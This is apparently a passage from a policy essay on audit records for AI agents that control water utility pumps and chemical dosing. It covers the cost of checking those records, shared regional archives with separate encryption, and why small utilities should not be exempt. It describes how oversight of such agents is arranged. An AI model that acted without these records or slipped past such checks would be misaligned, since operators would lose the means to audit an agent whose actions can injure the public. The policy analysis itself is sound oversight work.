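Fixed fields keep search costs low, but somebody still has to check regularly that the records are arriving and that the company can retrieve them. Suppose this takes half a day a week, or 26 days a year. If a working day costs $400, the checks cost $10,400 a year, more than 400 times the cost of storing one agent's records.

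The objection is therefore right about staffing and security, and it would be a mistake to require every small utility to build its own system. Most of the work can be shared. A supplier can build the recorder once for all its customers, and a regional association or state agency could store the records, test them and employ people who can interpret them. A shared archive would be a more attractive target for attackers, so each utility's records should have separate access controls and encryption keys.

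An exemption for small utilities would be harder to justify. An agent that overdoses a town's water with chemicals can injure people whether the utility has 500 customers or 500,000. A utility that can't afford the full set of records, even with shared services, can still use an agent that only advises, which requires the shorter list. But a plant with nobody on duty at night may have the most to gain from an agent that can act alone. Public money for a shared recording service would address that better than letting the agent control the pumps without one.
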